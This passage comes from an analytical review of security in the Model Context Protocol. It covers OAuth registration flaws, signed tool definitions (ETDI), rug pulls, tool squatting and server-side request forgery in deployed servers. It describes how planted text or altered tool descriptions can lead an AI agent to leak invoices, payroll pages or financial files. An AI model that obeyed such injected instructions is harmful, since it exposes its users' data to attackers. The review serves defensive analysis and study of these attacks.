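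The main registration flaw, found on 114 servers, let anyone register a client with any return address. After a user approves access, the authorization server sends a one-time code to the client's return address, and the client exchanges the code for a token. An attacker can register a client with their own address and persuade a user to click its login link. The user logs in on the genuine site, but the code goes to the attacker. One server with this flaw gave AI coding tools access to an application's error-monitoring data.

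In open client environments, the main protection for the authorization code is PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). The client generates a secret for each login and sends a hash of it with the first request. It reveals the secret when it redeems the code, so someone who only intercepts the code can't use it. 81 servers accepted logins without PKCE or with a weak form that sends the secret unhashed. On 72 servers, the consent page didn't show where the code would be sent, which makes it easier for a malicious program on the user's machine to collect it.

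These problems need separate fixes. PKCE wouldn't stop the registration attack, because the attacker starts the login and so knows the secret. Multi-factor login wouldn't either, because the real user completes the login. Even DPoP would fail, because the authorization server would bind the new token to the attacker's key.

Zhou and colleagues chose servers that advertised dynamic registration, so the 96.6% applies only to such servers. They had to exclude 316 servers because of strict enterprise access controls, and these may have been among the best protected. The search engines also miss servers on private networks, where many companies would put them. For safety, the researchers used their own accounts and did not take over any real user's account.

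OAuth flaws are also common outside MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one threat unaddressed, so it is less surprising that all 119 servers had a flaw. It is more useful to know that nearly all of them shared one specific flaw, open registration with any return address.

### Clients that cannot keep a secret

Narajala and Habler don't mention dynamic client registration or PKCE, although the MCP specification already included both when they posted their paper. A company that followed OAuth 2.1, the current draft of the standard, would get PKCE anyway, but it would find no warning in the paper about open client registration.

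Strong client authentication, which Narajala and Habler demand, would block the registration attack if a company enforced it. An authorization server that issued tokens only to clients with company certificates would refuse the attacker's client. But many MCP clients are desktop programs. If a vendor puts the same secret key in every copy, anyone who downloads the program can extract the key and use it to impersonate the program.

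Whether a client can meet the demand depends on who runs it. An assistant on a company's own servers can keep a private key, and a company can install a separate certificate on each laptop it manages. A public desktop program can create its own key on each machine, but this only proves that later requests come from the same installation, not that the program is genuine. For such clients, an authorization server has to rely on PKCE, strict checks of return addresses and a clear consent page. The paper does not distinguish between these cases.

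### How MCP's own rules changed

The first version of MCP, in November 2024, had no authorization framework. The revision of 26 March 2025 added one (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2025), 16 days before the first version of Narajala and Habler's paper. The new rules adopted OAuth 2.1, required PKCE for all clients and strongly recommended dynamic registration (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Clients also had to send their authorization with every HTTP request, even within a session.

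In June 2025, the Model Context Protocol (2025) maintainers made audience restriction mandatory. A client had to name the server for which it wanted a token, and a server had to reject tokens meant for other servers. Servers also could not pass a client's token on to another service. In November, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) made dynamic registration a fallback to the Client ID Metadata Document, a file at the client's own web address that lists its name and permitted return addresses. An attacker can publish such a file only at an address the attacker controls, and an authorization server can check that address against a list of trusted domains.

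The revision of 28 July 2026 deprecated dynamic registration, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), though it still works with older systems. The revision also addresses a risk of connecting one client to many servers. An attacker who runs one authorization server may trick the client into sending it a code issued by a legitimate one. Clients must now compare the issuer's name in a login response with the name they expected. But authorization servers only "should" include the name, and if a server neither includes it nor advertises support for it, the client proceeds without the check.

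The table compares the paper's recommendations with Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026).

| Narajala and Habler's recommendation | MCP rules of July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Client authentication by mutual TLS or signed statement | Not required |
| Multi-factor login for users | Left to the authorization server |
| Short-lived tokens | Recommended |
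| Narrow scopes | Recommended |
| Audience restriction | Required |
| Tokens bound to their holder | Not mentioned |
| Just-in-time access | Partly covered by requests for extra scopes |
| Authorization on every request | Valid token required; finer decisions left to the server |

Narajala and Habler recommended audience restriction two months before MCP required it, but this doesn't show that they influenced the change. MCP's maintainers took the mechanism from an existing OAuth standard and didn't credit the paper in their lists of changes.

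The match on just-in-time access is also only partial. When a task needs more permission, a client should request the new scopes together with those it already has. Its permissions can therefore build up over a series of tasks, while just-in-time access would withdraw each one after use.

These requirements apply only to systems that support authorization, which is still optional in MCP. Local servers that exchange messages directly with the host should not follow them and should instead take their credentials from the environment they run in. The customer-records server could therefore have had no login and still complied with the protocol. *Compatibility at a Cost* (2026) makes the broader criticism that MCP's many optional clauses lead to software kits that developers can easily misuse.

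### What the 2026 revision leaves to developers

MCP no longer has protocol-level sessions, so an attacker can no longer steal a session identifier. This fits Narajala and Habler's advice to authorize every request, but their advice to isolate and monitor sessions now works only if each application tracks its own.

A server that needs to remember something between calls can give the model a handle, a piece of text that the model sends back later. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, in *The New MCP Specification*, warn that an attacker who guesses or alters a handle could take over another user's task. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, describes a handle exposed through prompt injection as a valid credential. That is true only if the server accepts the handle without other proof of identity. A server that ties each handle to a user and checks that user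 against the access token would reject a stolen handle sent from another account.

Gateways have a similar problem. According to the Model Context Protocol announcement, each request now carries the tool's name in an HTTP header, so a gateway can make decisions without reading the message body. Zavodchik and colleagues point out that an attacker could put a permitted tool in the header and a different one in the body. The protocol revision defines an error for such mismatches, but the server has to compare the two to detect them. Zavodchik and colleagues also warn developers not to trust unsigned metadata from the client, such as a claim to be an administrator.

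Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* (2026) argues that the new rules identify the application but not the agent inside it. If 200 agents run in one application, they share an identity, and the server can't tell which one made a call. A company may also want a reporting agent to read a ledger but never transfer money, which requires a decision about each tool and sometimes its arguments. Tigera sells a product for this purpose, but the rules do leave this gap. Narajala and Habler recommend checking the purpose of each call and logging each authorization decision, but they don't explain how to give each agent its own identity.

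## Approved tools that change and servers that are breached

Access controls limit who can call a tool, but they don't ensure that the tool still does what the company approved. In a rug pull, a supplier or attacker changes a tool after approval, and people keep using it because they trust the earlier review. *MCPXKIT* (2025), a toolkit for analyzing MCP attacks, credits Invariant Labs with first proposing the attack.

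*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of MCP threats, lists several ways an approved tool can become harmful. An attacker can swap the tool's description after a security audit, redirect calls to another address, add a backdoor to the code while leaving the interface alone, or compromise a software library that the tool uses. A series of small changes can also make a tool harmful without any one change looking suspicious. According to *MCP-38*, current MCP clients don't alert users when a tool's definition changes. DZone summarizes a similar warning from Microsoft in June 2026 that a tool's description can change after approval without triggering an alert, because each call still looks normal.

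In September 2025, the postmark-mcp package, which contained a backdoor, became the first confirmed malicious MCP server in the wild, according to the security company CloudSEK.

### Vetting, signing and recertification

Narajala and Habler recommend a sequence of checks that applies to "rug pulls", though they don't use that term. Before approving a tool, a company scans its source code, runs it to observe its behavior, and checks its dependencies for known flaws. For complex or high-risk tools, reviewers may also read the code by hand or try to break in. Staff from security, data governance, privacy, legal and the business then decide whether to approve the tool.

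A trusted party signs the code, and the company records the approved version and its cryptographic hash in a registry that is hard to alter. The client verifies the signature before running the tool. The company also reviews deployed tools periodically, which Narajala and Habler call recertification, but they don't say how often. With yearly reviews alone, a changed tool could stay in use for almost a year, so the automatic checks matter more.

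A hash is a short string computed from a longer text, and in practice any change to the text produces a different string. Suppose a company approves a currency converter with the description "Converts an amount from one currency to another." The registry stores the description's hash, which begins with, say, 7c1e. A month later, the supplier adds an instruction for the model to include the user's latest invoice in every request. The client fetches the new description and computes its hash, which begins with b83a. The hashes don't match, so the client blocks the tool until someone reviews it.

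The client has to repeat this check whenever it fetches the tool list, and the hash has to cover the whole definition. The Coalition for Secure AI describes attacks that add hidden parameters or malicious default values to a tool's schema, which a hash of the description alone would miss. A mismatch also doesn't show whether a change is harmful, so the client would have blocked the tool even if the supplier had only corrected a spelling mistake.

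A valid signature shows who signed a tool description and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it was harmless. If the reviewers missed a hidden instruction, the client will keep accepting the poisoned description because its hash matches.

A signature on a description also can't show what code a remote server runs, because the client receives only descriptions and results from the server. The operator can replace the program without changing the description, and the hash will still match. Code signing therefore works best for software the company runs itself. The Coalition for Secure AI also lists remote attestation, in which a machine supplies cryptographic evidence of the software it is running, but a supplier has to support it.

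A server's address can also change owners. Muncaster (2026), in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*, reports that Ox Security, a security vendor, analyzed three public registries and found that more than 2% of 5,095 hostnames no longer led to a server. Some were available to buy. A buyer could pass a hash check by copying the old server's descriptions exactly. Certificate pinning, which Narajala and Habler recommend for all MCP traffic, would probably detect the change, because the client accepts only a certificate or key it has already stored.

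Ox Security also tested lasting approvals in Anthropic's Claude Code. A malicious server asked to read a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then obtained a sensitive file without another prompt. Anthropic replied that this was the documented behavior. Recertifying the tool would not help here unless the enterprise also reviewed the permissions its users had granted.

### A registry against tool squatting

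Later in April 2025, Narajala, Huang and Habler developed the registry idea in *Securing GenAI Multi-Agent Systems Against Tool Squatting*. Tool squatting means registering or describing a tool deceptively so that agents mistake it for something else. In one example, an insider edits the description of a company's data aggregator so that agents also send sales data to an outside "backup" service. A registry with the approved description would reveal the edit.

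In their design, only an administrator can register tools and agents. An agent must log in before searching the registry, and the search returns only tools that its permissions might allow. To use one, the agent requests access and receives a short-lived credential. If a tool turns out to be dangerous, the administrator can remove it and invalidate its credentials.

Each tool also has a trust score, based on factors such as the age of its version, known flaws in its dependencies and the supplier's record of fixing problems. In a sample entry, a text summarizer has a score of 92, and a company can set a minimum score for access. The score helps with neglected software but less with a rug pull, because a supplier who adds a backdoor can still keep every dependency up to date. The score could then stay high until someone discovers the backdoor.

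Narajala and colleagues assume a trusted administrator, even though in another of their examples a rogue administrator registers a malicious code scanner. They suggest two-person review as an option, which would make such an attack harder. They outline a possible proof of concept but report no tests, and they leave simulated attacks and the trust score formula to future work.

### ETDI step by step

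Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, address rug pulls directly. Their Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, posted in June 2025, adds signed and versioned tool definitions to MCP. It works as follows:

1. The supplier creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private key secret and gives clients the public key.
2. The supplier writes a definition containing the tool's name, description, input and output formats, version and permissions, and signs it.
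3. The client checks the signature with the public key and rejects the tool if the check fails.
4. The client looks for an earlier approval. It asks the user to approve any new tool, any new version, and any definition that has changed under the same version number.
5. The client stores the approved version, its hash and its permissions for the next comparison.

Bhatt and colleagues add two layers. The first is OAuth, where a trusted identity provider issues a token tied to a particular tool, version and set of permissions, and can revoke it. The second is a policy engine that checks each call against the company's rules, using details such as the tool's identity, the file requested and the time of day. A related check limits which tools may call one another, so that a tool with few permissions can't get around its limits by calling a more powerful one.

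In step 4, if a server offers an older version than the approved one, the sample code logs a warning, then stores the older version as approved without asking the user. A comment in the code leaves the choice to allow, warn or block to company policy. Unless a developer implements that choice, an attacker could bring back a correctly signed version with a known flaw.

In the paper's example of a rug pull, a user approves a "Daily Wallpaper" tool that may use the internet and change the desktop background. Weeks later, the operator changes the server's code so that the tool also searches the user's documents for financial files and uploads them. The version number stays the same. If the tool's definition does too, ETDI's signature and hash checks will pass.

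Bhatt and colleagues suggest including a hash of the tool's API contract, the formal description of the requests it accepts and the responses it gives. But the operator can make the tool steal files without changing that contract. ETDI requires a new version for any change in functionality, but a malicious operator can ignore this rule. The policy engine could block the theft if every attempt to open a file went through it. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that someone would have to certify or audit the clients and servers to ensure this.

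Narajala and Habler also say that ETDI prevents tool poisoning, but by this they mainly mean that it prevents impersonation of a trusted tool. A supplier can still put hidden instructions in its own tool's description and sign the description with its valid key.

### Implementation and adoption

Bhatt and colleagues released code to show that ETDI is feasible. They report no experiments, so they give no figures for how many attacks it stops or how much delay it adds.

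PyPI, the main public index of Python software, hosts an installable version titled *Model Context Protocol Python SDK with ETDI Security*. The package includes a test suite and works with ordinary MCP servers, but its security features are optional, and the sample client configuration allows tools without ETDI. PyPI lists one release, 1.0.1, and its files have no provenance data to show how the developers built or published them.

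There is little sign that other projects have adopted ETDI, though several are pursuing similar ideas. SEP-1766, a proposed change to MCP, would require servers to publish a hash for every tool. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026) reports that the proposal was still open on 1 May 2026 and that MCP Hangar already implements the proposal's core functions. A separate draft submitted to the IETF, a body that develops internet standards, covers signed tool definitions and rug pull detection.

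The official MCP registry offers weaker protection. Real Python (2026) reported in August that the registry verifies a publisher's identity through GitHub or domain ownership, but neither requires signed code nor reviews what a server does. A company that wants the vetting Narajala and Habler describe therefore has to do it itself or pay someone else to.

### Does the framework only react?

Narajala and Habler recommend code scans, dependency checks and sandbox tests before deployment, and signature checks before execution. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) is therefore inaccurate when it groups their framework with monitoring tools that "cannot prevent malicious code deployment or detect pre-execution risks".

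The criticism is fairer as a comment on detail, because Narajala and Habler name types of scan but give no rules for finding dangerous MCP code. Li and colleagues built a scanner that looks for calls to sensitive programming interfaces, such as those for opening files or starting other programs. They ran it on 2,562 MCP applications from the directory MCP Market.

The scanner found network calls in 1,438 servers (56%), system calls in 1,237 (48%), file operations in 613 (24%) and memory operations in 25 (1%). Li and colleagues describe these servers as affected by threats, but the figures show only what the servers can do, not how many are malicious or vulnerable. A weather tool, for example, needs network access to fetch a forecast.

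Li and colleagues also conclude that less popular servers make riskier calls, because those with 0 to 10 GitHub stars account for 1,837 "API calls", far more than any other group. But the totals for all the groups add up to exactly 2,562, the number of applications in the study. The network, system and file columns likewise add up to the numbers of affected servers. The table therefore appears to count servers, and most servers simply have few stars. Shares calculated from the same data point the other way:

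| GitHub stars | Servers | Network calls | System calls | File operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 1,837 | 59% | 45% | 20% |
| 11–100 | 504 | 48% | 47% | 24% |
| 101–1,000 | 164 | 47% | 68% | 52% |
| Over 1,000 | 57 | 74% | 93% | 67% |

Popular projects may simply contain more code, and so more chances for a match. Still, a company shouldn't substitute popularity for vetting. A scan also doesn't cover later updates, so the company has to repeat it for each new version.

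### A flaw shared by Google, JPMorgan and public bodies

A server that never changes can also be dangerous if the approved code contained a flaw. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that Google, JPMorgan Chase, the software company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang all fixed server-side request forgery flaws in their MCP servers. Independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin had reported all five.

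Suppose a server has a tool that fetches a web page from an address the agent supplies. An attacker plants text in a document that leads the agent to request an internal payroll page. The attacker, who is outside the company, can't reach that page, but the server can, and it returns the contents to the agent. The attacker then needs a way to get the data out, such as another tool that sends messages.

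Checking the address once may not be enough, because a permitted website can redirect the server to an internal one. In DNS rebinding, the attacker's domain name points to a harmless machine during the check and to an internal machine when the server connects. Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases lacked a restrictive redirect policy and didn't check the IP addresses of its targets. The flaw was rated 8.0 out of 10 for severity. Google's fix guards against rebinding and adds lists of allowed and blocked addresses.

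JPMorgan's server had two tools that fetched content. One checked addresses against a list of permitted domains, but the other fetched any address. According to Mohiuddin, JPMorgan had adapted the software from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller. A review of the original project would have missed the flaw, so a company also has to vet its own modifications.

Mohiuddin had argued in May that the problem was structural and predicted that unrelated teams would make the same mistake. The five fixes fit this prediction, but Stanciuc doesn't report how many servers he examined without finding the flaw. Request forgery is also a familiar problem in ordinary web software, so the cases don't show that MCP causes it. Mohiuddin said in October that five US federal servers still had unresolved findings, including a server for Veterans Affairs claims.

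In a June 2026 draft, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, Syed writes that MCP defines no binding security requirements. This is too strong, since MCP already had mandatory rules for access tokens, though a valid token doesn't make the address in a request safe.

### What containment would limit

Narajala and Habler don't mention request forgery by name. Their format checks would probably accept the payroll address, because it is a valid web address. Their containment controls offer more protection.

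Network segmentation would help most. If the server sits in its own segment and the firewall blocks connections to the payroll system, the request fails despite the flaw. Outbound filtering can also limit the server to the few destinations it needs. A tool that reads any public website needs too many destinations to list, but the company can still block internal addresses. A firewall that checks the IP address of each connection would also stop attackers from using DNS rebinding to reach them.

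Restricted containers would do less against a forged request, which uses the server's normal ability to connect to other systems. A read-only file system and limited system privileges make it harder for an attacker to take over the machine. These restrictions are more useful if the attacker finds a second flaw and can run code.

Narajala and Habler also recommend a central secrets manager that supplies keys when needed, so servers don't store them in files and an attacker finds less on a breached server. Giving each server separate credentials would also stop the attacker from using one server's key on another. But if the flawed server attaches a valid key to its outgoing requests, a forged request may carry that key too.

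Leak filters could redact bank details from the payroll page before it reaches the agent. They wouldn't check data that the server sent directly to an attacker, so outbound filtering would have to block it. Central logs could show that a public web tool had requested an internal address, and automated software could then disable the tool, though the attacker might already have the first page.

Network controls don't cover every flaw. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, a fault in Asana's AI service in May 2025 exposed data across customer organizations and affected up to 1,000 enterprises. A firewall around the service would not have helped, because the exposure occurred inside it. Narajala and Habler's advice to isolate sessions is more relevant, though a server with many customers also has to separate their stored data.

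### How common weak servers are

The most detailed academic survey from 2026 is *MCP-in-SoS*, by Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues. They collected 222 open-source MCP servers written in Python, each with more than 100 GitHub stars, and scanned the code with two general analysis tools. They also ran a scanner made for MCP on some of the servers. The tools found at least one weakness in 191 servers (86%).

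In total, they reported 15,962 findings. Missing authorization was the most common (30.4%), followed by exposure of sensitive information (15.9%), missing authentication (15.3%), improper authentication (7.4%) and SQL injection (6.7%), in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query.

The 86% figure doesn't mean that attackers could break into 86% of servers. Kumar and colleagues used an AI model to draft 54 of their search queries and checked that the queries ran correctly, but they don't report how often a match was a real flaw. More than half of the findings concern authentication or authorization, and a local server that only its own host can reach may not need a login.

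Kumar and colleagues put 47.6% of the 191 servers in their "High" risk band and 18.3% in "Very High". They scaled the scores between the lowest and highest in the sample, so the bands compare servers with one another and don't measure the chance of an attack. They also found that 87% of servers with tool weaknesses, such as SQL injection, also had protocol weaknesses, such as missing authorization, and they describe this combination as a common attack path. But at least 81% of all affected servers had a protocol weakness, so the overlap is only slightly higher than expected by chance.

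Vendors have published larger surveys. According to CloudSEK, BlueRock Security found that 36.7% of more than 7,000 MCP servers were vulnerable to request forgery. Ox Security claimed in April 2026 that a flaw in Anthropic's MCP software kits could expose up to 200,000 instances to command execution, but Anthropic called the behavior expected. BlueRock and Ox both sell security products, and neither figure measures how many of these servers hold valuable data or have the kind of network controls that Narajala and Habler recommend.
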